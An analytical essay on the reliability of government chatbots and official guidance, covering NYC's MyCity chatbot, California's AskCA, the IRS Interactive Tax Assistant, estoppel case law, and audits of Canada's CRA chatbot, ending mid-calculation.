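Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. In the press release *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), the city promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages and articles, including on how to comply with regulations and "avoid violations and fines". The city described the chatbot as a beta, or test version. It also quoted Andrew Rigie, the head of a trade group for restaurants and bars, who welcomed the site because restaurant owners had to deal with "an alphabet soup of regulatory agencies", each with its own permits and requirements.

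Five months later, reporters asked the chatbot questions a business owner might ask. They published the results on 29 March 2024 in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. The chatbot told them that a restaurant could refuse cash, although the city council had passed a law against this in 2020. It also told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which New York State's labour department prohibits. According to Quartz, which tried some of the same questions, the answer about tips cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting.

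Reporters at The Markup also asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. Landlords do have to accept them, with a minor exception for some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot gave the right answer once, but when ten staff members asked the same question, it told all ten no. If each answer had independently had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million attempts. The errors very probably had a common cause, so a user who asked twice to make sure could easily have become more confident in a false answer.

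Rosalind Black, who directs citywide housing work at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot herself. It answered that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked. Rigie, who had praised the site at its launch, had by then seen errors himself and wanted the city to fix them quickly. Nobody knows whether any business acted on a false answer.

Adams admitted the following week that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", but he kept it online. Offenhartz (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *New York City's AI chatbot* that the mayor argued that letting users find problems was a normal part of developing technology, and that only "those who are fearful" would withdraw it. He had a point, since the public will ask questions that no test team has thought of. But users may learn that the chatbot's legal information was wrong by being fined.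 Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called his approach "reckless and irresponsible". The day after he defended it, the chatbot was still wrongly stating that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

The city changed the disclaimer after the tests. At the time of the tests, the page described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note said it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", and another sentence suggested checking answers against the links, although many answers had none. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the city later called the chatbot "a beta product" whose answers might be "inaccurate or incomplete". The city told users to double-check answers using the links or the MyCity Business site, and not to "use its responses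 as legal or professional advice". When a reporter asked the chatbot after this change whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

According to the same article, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, brought up Air Canada's chatbot at a panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said, because a government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

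In a council hearing summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, described moving the chatbot from the language model GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and adding new controls on its responses. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general.

On 30 December 2025 the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published a critical audit, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors asked about a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information because it covered only city government topics. They asked again in the same words and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps failed until they corrected its word order, and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. Most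 of the faults they describe in detail are refusals and inconsistencies, which are less dangerous than a confident but false statement that a boss may take a share of workers' tips.

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations and said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had based this figure on the number of prompts it had recorded, not the number of questions people had asked. They calculated that the rate for August 2025 should have been between 84.8% and 92.7%, and noted that the office had also left out answers it had classed as having room for improvement.

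The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 respondents rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The office reported negative feedback on about 2.25% of all responses, which roughly matches 50 negative ratings among 2,200 questions. Neither percentage is a good measure of accuracy, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating, and an employer who believes a false answer about tips has no reason to complain.

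More than two years after the launch, the office still had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta. Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026 and, according to Vice, discussed the chatbot at a press conference on 28 January. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He was explaining how he would deal with a $12 billion budget gap, and he acknowledged that scrapping the chatbot would hardly reduce it. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

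### What a speaker needs before stating something as fact

In philosophy, an *assertion norm* is a rule about what a speaker must know or have reason to believe before stating something as fact. In Timothy Williamson's strict version, speakers must assert only what they know. He compares this rule to the rules of chess, which partly define the game.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for his view, much of it from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a statement, even if the speaker never claimed to know anything. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. Many people also think it wrong to state flatly, before the result is announced, that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery.

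Matt Weiner argues that the norm requires only truth, since people properly make predictions without knowing that they will come true. Jennifer Lackey argues that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement. Her norm permits a false statement if the evidence for it was good, and it doesn't require the speaker to actually believe the statement. For example, an engineer with overwhelming evidence that a bridge is safe could tell drivers so, even if an accident years ago has left her unable to believe it. This makes Lackey's norm easier to apply to institutions and machines, whose beliefs are hard to identify.

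The MyCity answer "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips" broke all three norms. It was false, so it broke Weiner's norm. Nobody can know something false, so it also broke Williamson's. It might have met Lackey's if the city had had good evidence for it, but the state's public rule prohibited employers from taking a cut of tips.

The city was responsible for the breach because the chatbot spoke on its behalf, much as Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline. Microsoft supplied the underlying AI service but told employers nothing about tips in its own name.

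Defenders of the knowledge norm distinguish breaking the rule from deserving blame. A speaker who reasonably but wrongly thought she knew something has broken the rule but has an excuse. The city may have had such an excuse in the first months, depending on how carefully it had tested the chatbot. There is little evidence that it tested carefully. The New York City Comptroller's auditors received a one-page summary of a 2023 test, without enough detail to tell whether the test had covered inaccurate answers. After 29 March 2024 the city no longer had this excuse for wrong answers on the topics in the article, because the mayor had told his staff to fix them and had left the chatbot running in the meantime.

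A landlord who believed a correct answer from the chatbot could still have been right only by luck. When Quartz asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot correctly said yes. The city knew the rule and stated it on its own website, so the answer seems to satisfy all three norms. But the city's knowledge had little influence on the answer, since the same chatbot had given ten other people the wrong answer about vouchers.

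For this reason it seems better to apply the norm to the decision to let a chatbot answer, and not only to each sentence it produces. A city ought first to know, or at least have good reason to believe, that the answers will be true. These two standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the office's figure of 95% was right and the city knew nothing else about a particular answer. The city would have good reason to believe the answer, so under Lackey's norm it could probably state it flatly. A defender of the knowledge norm could object that the answer is too much like the lottery ticket, where a high probability is not enough for knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, because human officials also make mistakes and people still credit them with knowledge. But an official who is unsure about the rule on tips can often tell that she is unsure and look it up, while the chatbot gave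 false answers as confidently as true ones.

### Giving one's word and taking it back

While assertion norms concern what a speaker needs in order to assert something, the *assurance view* of testimony concerns what the hearer gets from being told. In an example from a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sang-Hee tells the reviewer that the store closes early tonight, and he changes his plans. He could have learned this from evidence, such as seeing the staff lock up, but Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that being told gives a hearer a different kind of reason. On this view, Sang-Hee's words give the reviewer a reason to believe her because she freely takes responsibility for their truth. Edward Hinchman holds a related view, that telling people something is inviting them to trust you.

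The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists the assurance view among the grounds for demanding less of hearers. The view is attractive because a hearer should not have to repeat all the speaker's checking if the speaker has taken responsibility for a claim. But taking responsibility does not make a claim true, and a confident but ill-informed speaker can give an assurance as easily as an expert. A defender can answer that an assurance is a good reason only when the speaker is in a position to give it. Nickel describes a version of the view that ties assurance to the norms of assertion. On a natural reading, a speaker who states something vouches that she has met the standard for stating it. This version suits official channels, since users cannot confirm for themselves that the city has met the standard.

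MyCity's answer on tips and the later disclaimer together amount to "You may take a cut of your workers' tips, but do not rely on this." The second half withdraws the city's assurance, much as in "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." An employer who heard an official say this in person would ask her what she meant. On the website, the conflict was easier to miss because the answer appeared without qualification in the chat window and the warning was elsewhere on the page.

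An employer who accepts the withdrawal can still treat the answer as evidence, but she needs some idea of how often the chatbot is wrong. The only estimate in the original note was "occasionally", which was badly misleading for a question that the chatbot had answered wrongly for all ten people who asked it.

The disclaimer was also much less useful than an ordinary hedge. An accountant who says "I think" about one deduction but not the others shows her client which one to check. The city's warning applied equally to every answer, from the address of a licensing office to the law on tips, so it didn't help users decide what to check first.

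The beta label does little to lower the standard for the chatbot's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several philosophers who think the standard for assertion varies with context. In Sanford Goldberg's version, it depends partly on what the speaker and hearer can reasonably take each other to expect, given the hearer's needs and how good the information on the subject is likely to be. The chatbot's users needed to stay within the law, the city had invited them to ask how, and good information was available. A small note could hardly outweigh all of that, even for the users who read it.

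How much a disclaimer weakens a user's entitlement to believe an answer depends on what the disclaimer says. A warning that a source may occasionally be wrong is a weak defeater, because it is true of every source, and people are still entitled to believe officials even though they know officials make mistakes. "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice" is a much stronger defeater, because the city is refusing to stand behind a particular use. An employer who had read and understood this warning would not be entitled to take her workers' tips based on the chatbot's answer alone.

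But the city had promoted the chatbot for that use. Whether an employer may share the tips is a legal question, and so is almost any question about avoiding violations and fines. Users who obeyed the revised disclaimer could not rely on the chatbot for much of what the launch release had promised. If they ignored it, as the city could expect many to do, the disclaimer mainly allowed the city to say afterwards that it had warned them.

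### California's conditions of use

California has been more open about a similar tool. The state's Office of Data and Innovation developed AskCA, an AI assistant for state and local services, with help from Anthropic's Claude model. *Government, made easier* (Office of the Governor of California, 9 September 2026) announced the tool, promised answers "backed by verified sources", and quoted Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that people who need help "shouldn't have to become an expert in government to find it". The prototype grew out of the response to the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, and its builders tested it early on with survivors and people leading the recovery.

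The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Conditions of use* (2026) came into force three weeks later. The office warns that the AI may give information that is wrong, out of date or unsuitable for the user's situation, and asks users to double-check anything important "with the actual state agency". It "values, but does not guarantee" the accuracy of the content, and disclaims liability for errors and omissions, so users proceed at their own risk.

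This note is better than MyCity's first one because it uses plain language, warns that a correct general rule may not fit a particular case, and directs users to a body responsible for the rule. The state also began by recruiting adult volunteers to test AskCA, and testers have good reason to expect mistakes.

Still, the conditions fit poorly with the tool's purpose. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *About AskCA* explains that the state has hundreds of agencies, departments, programmes and websites, and that people often struggle to work out where to go. AskCA is supposed to work that out for them. It can make double-checking easier by identifying the right agency and linking to it. But someone whose house has burned down would then have to contact the agency and explain her situation again, which is much of the work she had hoped to avoid.

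The office does promise to review conversations for errors, correct the assistant when something is wrong and work with independent partners to evaluate it. These promises about how it runs the system give users some reason to expect the assistant to improve, but they are not a guarantee that any answer it gives today is correct.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

There is still a good case for disclaimers. A city that knows its chatbot makes mistakes would be deceiving people if it kept quiet about them. A disclaimer can also change what an answer is for. Someone who moves from "it's on Tuesday" to "I think it's on Tuesday" is making a weaker claim, and nobody accuses her of contradicting herself. Similarly, an institution can offer a chatbot's answer as a pointer to a source, much like an entry in a library catalogue, which is useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong shelf, provided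 people can look at the shelf themselves.

A warning and a link to the source work well together when the answer is easy to check. Suppose a café owner asks whether she can refuse cash, and the chatbot wrongly says yes but links to a city page that clearly states the 2020 law. She finds the mistake in a minute and still reaches the right page faster than by searching, so even a mediocre chatbot might save her time.

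A little arithmetic shows where the defence stops working. Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss to the user from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. Checking is worth the trouble when

*eL* > *c*.

If one answer in ten is wrong and a mistake would cost $2,000, the expected loss from not checking is $200. Five minutes reading a linked page is worthwhile, but a $300 lawyer is not. On these figures, a user whose only dependable check is the lawyer would do better to act on the answer unchecked or drop her plan. A general disclaimer does not make errors less likely (*e*), mistakes less expensive (*L*) or checking easier (*c*). It may correct her estimate of *e*, but only if it gives her some idea of how often the answers are wrong.

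The employer asking about tips would have found the chatbot's answer hard to check. Judging by its title, the city page the chatbot cited was about reporting tips, not about who could keep them. The rule she needed came from the state, and it was easy to misunderstand because employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. If she followed the city's instructions and searched the MyCity Business site without finding a prohibition, one could still exist elsewhere. To be confident that she had found every relevant rule, she would already need to know the law she was asking about.

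The Markup found similar errors when reporters asked questions in other languages. These errors can be harder to check for an owner who reads little English. She may be using the chatbot because she cannot easily read the official pages, so links to those pages are of little use to her.

An institution can have its chatbot decline such cases. After the first reports, New York improved some answers and, according to The Markup, also seemed to limit the kinds of question the chatbot would take. Unlike an answer with a disclaimer, a refusal does not offer assurance and then withdraw it, and the user knows she still needs an answer. However, the auditors found that the chatbot also turned away ordinary questions about rubbish collection and business licences. Refusing is probably still the better choice for legal questions whose answers users cannot check, provided the chatbot names someone who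 can answer.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Offenhartz that if a city uses a chatbot to replace a person, "you lose accountability while not getting anything in return". A disclaimer can add to this loss, because someone who asks an official about tips can insist on a definite answer or on speaking to someone else, while a chatbot user has only the warning.

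The arithmetic also leaves out some of the people who stand to lose. *L* is the user's loss, but when an employer wrongly takes a share of her workers' tips, much of the loss falls on them, and when a landlord wrongly refuses a voucher, it falls on the tenant. The employer and the landlord may even prefer the false answer, which gives them less reason to check it. The workers and the tenant never agreed to double-check the chatbot's answers and may never have seen the disclaimer.

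## Who bears the loss when official advice is wrong: United States tax and benefits guidance

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. By contrast, when a United States federal agency gives someone wrong advice about a tax or a benefit, the person usually bears the loss, even if they asked a sensible question and have the answer in writing. Courts mostly settled who bears this loss long before chatbots existed, and federal agencies now use automated tools to answer tens of millions of questions about the law.

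### Simple answers to complicated law

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, runs the Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA), one of the most developed of these tools. It grew out of a program the IRS created in 2008 for its telephone staff, who had been looking up answers in printed publications and sometimes giving callers conflicting ones. The public version followed in 2010. A user picks a topic, such as "Do I Need to File a Tax Return?", answers a series of set questions and reaches a screen headed "Answers". No language model composes the text. Lawsky's *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* describes such government programs as using the user's entries to choose which prewritten text to return.

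Two American law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, studied automated guidance tools across the federal government between 2019 and 2023. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky 2023) reports that the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA) covered 55 topics in January 2021 and normally received about two and a half million visits a year. They found that it was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but less so where the law was complicated or unsettled.

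Blank and Osofsky (2025) call the underlying problem *simplexity*, which occurs when the government explains the law clearly and simply without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce it. For example, an explanation may leave out an exception that is still in force. Agencies have reasons to do this, since a federal statute requires them to write clearly and concisely, and one official told the researchers that people "don't read and they don't want a lot of content". An omission may do little harm in a general introduction, but it can do more in ITA's answers, which are about the user's own expenses.

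One of Blank and Osofsky's examples is a salesman at a car dealership who wants an MBA so he can move into management. He asks ITA whether he can deduct the cost. ITA asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or employer, and he answers no, because the dealership has no such rule for managers. After a few more questions, ITA tells him the expenses are deductible.

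The law is much less certain. The IRS has often challenged deductions for MBA fees, and has both won and lost. The Tax Court refused one such deduction in 1988 and allowed another in 2005. The result can depend on details of a person's work and reasons for studying that ITA's yes-or-no questions did not cover. An accurate answer would have been that he might be able to deduct the cost but that the IRS might dispute it. (The example works best if the salesman is self-employed, because since 2018 most employees have not been able to deduct such costs at all.)

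ITA can also make the opposite mistake. In another example, a student has a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and attend fundraising events. ITA asks how much of the scholarship is payment for services she has to perform. Her parents choose "All", and ITA replies that the scholarship is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would continue it even when the student cannot take part, for example because of an injury. Whether hers qualifies depends on its terms, which ITA does not ask about. This error is harder to discover than the salesman's, since the IRS has little reason to question a return that reports too much income.

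### The tools in 2026

The IRS had not moved all its public tools to generative AI by 2026. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that a separate chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return gives preprogrammed responses and uses no generative AI. IRS officials told the auditors that the agency's AI strategy was on hold indefinitely while they waited for the Treasury's. That may be changing, since Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reported a new push for AI in October.

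Prewritten answers can still fail. In March 2025 the auditors typed 53 search terms into the collection chatbot. For 44 of them, it either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. Some terms produced lines of computer code. Most of the faults they describe are failures to help, not false statements about the law, but the IRS had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy. At the end of a session, the chatbot told users that the agency was collecting their feedback to improve the service, but officials admitted to the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed it. The IRS has since told TIGTA that it has corrected the broken links and insufficient responses.

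Many taxpayers have few alternatives to these tools. *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) reports that callers to the agency's compliance lines got through only 34% of the time in the 2026 filing season. The IRS had cut its workforce from about 102,000 to about 74,000 during 2025.

Taxpayers who see an IRS employee in person may not get a better answer. Auditors posing as taxpayers visited IRS assistance centres in 2025, and TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) reports that staff gave wrong answers in 28 of the 61 visits in which they provided full assistance. The results are not a reliable estimate of how often staff are wrong, because the auditors chose centres near their own offices and 20 of the 28 errors were on one question, about recovering a share of a joint refund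 when a spouse has old tax debts.

The auditors counted a staff member's answer as correct if it matched the answer from the internal version of ITA. IRS rules require staff at these centres to use that version for any tax question it covers, and the agency has warned them that they could be disciplined for refusing. If the internal version treats MBA fees as ITA did, the auditors would have marked an employee wrong for telling the car salesman that the law was unsettled.

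### A wheat crop and a disability pension

People who lose money by relying on a private company's word can sometimes use *estoppel*, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement after someone else has reasonably acted on it. American courts have been very reluctant to apply this rule to the federal government.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In 1945 the Merrills, Idaho farmers, applied for crop insurance from the federally owned corporation. They told the local committee acting for the corporation that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee advised them the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application. After drought destroyed most of the crop, the corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded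 reseeded wheat.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the corporation, holding that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that the official is acting within their authority. Because the regulation had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, it bound the Merrills whether or not they had seen it. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to suppose that every farmer knew what the Federal Register contained. He accepted that people should "turn square corners" when dealing with the government, but saw no reason why the government should not do the same for them.

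The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) are closer to the situation of someone using an official website. Charles Richmond, a welder for the Navy in San Diego, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight and received a disability pension. He also drove a school bus part-time, earning an average of $12,494 a year. Under the original rule, he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in two consecutive years. In 1982 Congress changed this to a single year.

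In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime and asked the Navy's civilian personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist there explained the old two-year rule and gave him a form that stated it. The Office of Personnel Management, which administered the pensions, had published the form in 1981, when it was correct. Richmond took the overtime and earned $19,936 that year. The agency then stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

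Richmond first appealed to a federal employment board. It rejected his case partly because his advice had come from the Navy, and remarked that the Office of Personnel Management would presumably have told him about the change, although the outdated form was that office's own. A federal appeals court then ruled in his favour, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. The majority held that the Treasury can pay out only what a statute authorises, and that an official's mistake cannot authorise more. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other kinds of cases, but noted that it had never upheld an estoppel claim for public money.

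Richmond earned about $7,400 more than his usual pay in 1986, nearly twice what he lost in benefits. But he had to work for that money, and he might have turned down the overtime if he had known the rule.

The outcome is usually the same for a taxpayer, even though the government is asking her for money rather than refusing to pay it. As Blank and Osofsky explain, courts have held that informal guidance cannot change the meaning of tax law, so the IRS could audit the car salesman and reject his deduction despite ITA's answer.

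### Relief from penalties

The law offers some relief, mostly from penalties. Suppose the IRS disallows the salesman's deduction and he owes another $5,000 in tax, plus interest. If the IRS also finds him negligent, it can add a 20% penalty of $1,000. Penalty relief can save him only that $1,000.

Even relief from the penalty is uncertain. Section 6404(f) of the tax code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees, but only if the advice answered a specific written request and the taxpayer relied on it reasonably and supplied adequate and accurate information. ITA's answers probably do not qualify. An IRS employee may well have written the text, but did so before the salesman asked anything, and it is doubtful that selecting options on a screen counts as a written request.

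He could also argue that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction. The regulations list the authorities that can support this defence, and Blank and Osofsky point out that neither ITA nor the IRS website is among them. Since 2021 the IRS has promised not to impose negligence penalties on taxpayers who relied reasonably and in good faith on its published FAQs, but it is unclear whether that promise covers ITA answers. A more general defence of reasonable cause and good faith depends on all the circumstances. A copy of ITA's questions and answers might help him with that defence, but he would need to have saved it himself, because the researchers found that no agency kept a public archive of its tool's old answers.

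Congress went further for Social Security and some related benefits. A 1989 law helps people who failed to apply because a Social Security Administration officer or employee misinformed them about their eligibility. If an employee wrongly told an eligible woman in March that she did not qualify, and she therefore did not apply until November, the agency must treat her as having applied in March. The law was written for human advisers, so a claimant misled by an automated tool would have to argue that the tool's text was an employee's statement. That argument would be easier to make about prewritten text than about a language model's answer. The law would not have helped Richmond, because he had lost his eligibility and not just missed a deadline.

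Congress can also pass a law to help named individuals, as it did for servicemen who had joined the wrong retirement plan after bad advice. But few people can expect Congress to take up a claim as small as $3,993.

### Reasons for the rule

The majority in *Richmond* relied mainly on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which allows money to leave the Treasury only when a law provides for it. If wrong advice could bind the Treasury, officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could tell people to ignore it, and the government would have to pay. Dishonest officials could also give wrong advice to get public money for their friends.

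The majority also predicted that liability would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice". Agencies would protect themselves by telling the public less, because no government can expect perfect answers from hundreds of thousands of employees. People who could not afford a lawyer or accountant would lose the most.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose, because he thought *Merrill* required it, but he called the constitutional argument "a red herring". Congress had already appropriated money for disability pensions, he reasoned, and the dispute was about the rules for paying it out. He imagined a disabled serviceman who is told by the government that joining the reserves will not affect his benefits. The government then calls him up briefly so that his extra earnings will permanently end his pension. Stevens doubted that the Court would apply its rule in that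 case.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and would have had the government pay Richmond. He argued that Congress expects the executive to carry out its laws fairly, and that courts had often read exceptions into strictly worded statutes for this reason. He also doubted the predictions about cost, because the Court had left open the possibility of estoppel against the government for almost thirty years with no noticeable drain on public funds.

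The majority's strongest argument is the one about Congress's control over spending, because it applies even when every official is honest. The prediction that agencies would give less advice is weaker, because it depends on how agencies would behave and the opinion contains little evidence about that.

An agency cannot supervise every conversation at every counter, but its lawyers can approve each prewritten answer in an automated tool like the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA), so it has less excuse for mistakes there. But a wrong sentence on a website could commit the Treasury to millions of dollars, while a clerk's error usually affects one person. Language models would bring back the difficulty the majority raised, since no lawyer could approve every answer in advance.

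As a compromise, Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies let users hold them to general statements that do not depend on the user's input. For personalised answers, they recommend that users at least be able to cite the tool as a defence against penalties. This seems fair, because a user may misunderstand a question but should not be penalised for carefully following official instructions. For benefits, however, under *Richmond* an agency could not honour a mistaken promise of money without authority from Congress.

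British courts are more willing than American courts to hold public bodies to their promises. Under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*, a court can enforce a clear official promise if breaking it would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. In a 1999 case, the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home where it had promised severely disabled residents they could live for life. Tax cases are harder to win. The taxpayer must have disclosed everything relevant, and Lord Justice Bingham held in 1989 that the official statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". In 2011 the UK Supreme Court accepted that published tax guidance could create a legitimate expectation, but the taxpayers lost because the booklet they relied on did not promise what they claimed clearly enough. An answer from GOV.UK Chat would probably fail Bingham's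 test too, because it comes with a warning about mistakes. British courts are also reluctant to enforce a promise that the public body had no legal power to make.

### What the IRS's refusal to be bound shows

The IRS asks taxpayers to treat ITA as a source of answers and requires its own staff to use the internal version, but ITA's answers do not bind the IRS in a dispute. Some officials at agencies with similar tools, who spoke to Blank and Osofsky, saw no conflict. They thought people did not really rely on the tools, because a person takes a legal position only when she fills in a form. But the salesman would claim the deduction on his form because ITA's answer was that he could.

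An agency's ordinary advice does not bind it whether the advice is right or wrong, so learning that a particular answer is not binding should not change a user's estimate of its accuracy. ITA's answer about a filing deadline has no more legal force than its answer about the MBA, but it is far more likely to be right. Refusing to stand behind a statement is often a sign of doubt when the speaker could have chosen to stand behind it. If a friend insists that a shop is open but won't bet a dollar on it, she is probably less sure than she sounds, because she could have taken the bet.

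The legal rule makes checking more worthwhile because it increases the user's loss from a wrong answer (*L* in the earlier arithmetic), since nobody will compensate her. It does not directly change the chance that the answer is wrong (*e*), although an agency that had to pay for its errors might take more care to avoid them.

Officials seem too confident in their tools. One told Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved it all. Approval is a good reason to expect few plain falsehoods, but a much weaker reason to think that an approved sentence fits a particular user's case. Blank and Osofsky also found that agencies mostly evaluated whether people found the tools helpful and easy to use, not how well the answers matched the law.

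The IRS allows taxpayers to rely on the rulings and procedures in its weekly Internal Revenue Bulletin and requires its employees to follow them. It does not publish ITA's answers there. Part of the reason may be that formal rulings take longer to prepare. But the difference also suggests that the IRS words the rulings to settle disputes and writes ITA's answers for ordinary cases. A user with an unusual case therefore has less reason to expect the IRS to agree with ITA's answer.

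She may not know that her case is unusual. The IRS often disputes deductions for MBA fees, but it left this out of ITA's answer, so the salesman had no reason to doubt the answer.

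## How accurate an official source has to be: the Canada Revenue Agency

Knowing how often a tax agency's answers are right helps a taxpayer decide whether to rely on them. The IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its collection chatbot. In Canada, federal auditors tested the tax agency's website chatbot and its phone staff, and both did badly.

### The audit of October 2025

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) collects federal taxes and pays many benefits. Its Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises people complete, accurate, clear and timely information. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which reports to Parliament, checked whether callers were getting it.

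Between February and May 2025 the auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres. They asked up to five general questions about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, none of which required an agent to open anyone's account. They also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 in each area. Many of those callers asked about their own accounts, for example the status of a child benefit application. The table shows how often agents' answers were accurate.

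| Area | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

In the auditors' own calls, only about a third of the answers on benefits and business taxes were complete, fewer than were accurate. Some callers would therefore have heard a true answer that left out something they needed. Blank and Osofsky found the same fault in the IRS's online assistant.

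The auditors also put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. The report does not name these other tools or print the questions, and it gives the tools one combined score.

Many people had little choice but to use the website. The agency received more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 financial year, and its agents answered just over 10 million of them.

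### Charlie and its successor

The Charlie that scored two out of six was a rule-based chatbot that answered from predetermined scripts, not generative AI, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The agency launched it in February 2020. Nardi's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) reports that people had since asked it more than 18 million questions, and that for a time the agency measured its accuracy at 70%.

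A generative version of the chatbot was already running during part of the audit. The Union of Taxation Employees' *Minutes of the Technological Change Sub-Committee Meeting* (2025) record a plan to run a test version alongside the old chatbot in the 2025 filing season, and The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation* reports that it launched in March. The Canada Revenue Agency's briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), report that this version answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August. The agency planned to increase the number of web pages the chatbot could draw on from 6,000 to more than 18,000 by early November.

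Nardi reports that Charlie was upgraded to generative AI that November and that, according to the agency, the upgraded version was about 90% accurate in pre-release tests. The article's headline nevertheless calls Charlie "new" and "wrong most of the time", although the low score came from the scripted chatbot that the new version replaced.

The public record for 2026 mostly covers how much the chatbot was used. Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the generative chatbot took more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April, but does not state how many it answered correctly. If the pre-release accuracy figure held, about 66,000 of its answers were wrong. Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* warns users that the information "may not be fully accurate" and that they use it at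 their own risk.

Outside evidence is limited. AllMind AI's *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, a brief summary of a press test, reports that tax expert Joseph Devaney found one plainly wrong response in nine conversations, and that the chatbot handled vague questions poorly.

The agency told Parliament that it could not precisely determine how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but an estimate from a random sample would be enough. If experts marked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the true rate would very probably be within about three percentage points of that. The agency already reviews more than 100,000 recorded phone calls a year, so it is used to working this way.

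Another federal team has published accuracy figures for AI Answers, a separate chatbot that covers several departments, including the CRA (Government of Canada, 2025). Its accuracy in three trials was 94%, 95% and 96.7%. Users asked 7,851 questions in total, and experts evaluated 30% of them. If the team chose those questions at random, the sampling error is only about one percentage point. The team was assessing its own product, but it showed that a government can measure a chatbot's accuracy on questions from real users.

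### How much six questions can show

Suppose Charlie had a true accuracy rate *p*, the share of questions it would get right if someone could ask it every question of the relevant kind. If the auditors drew *n* questions at random, the chance of exactly *k* correct answers is

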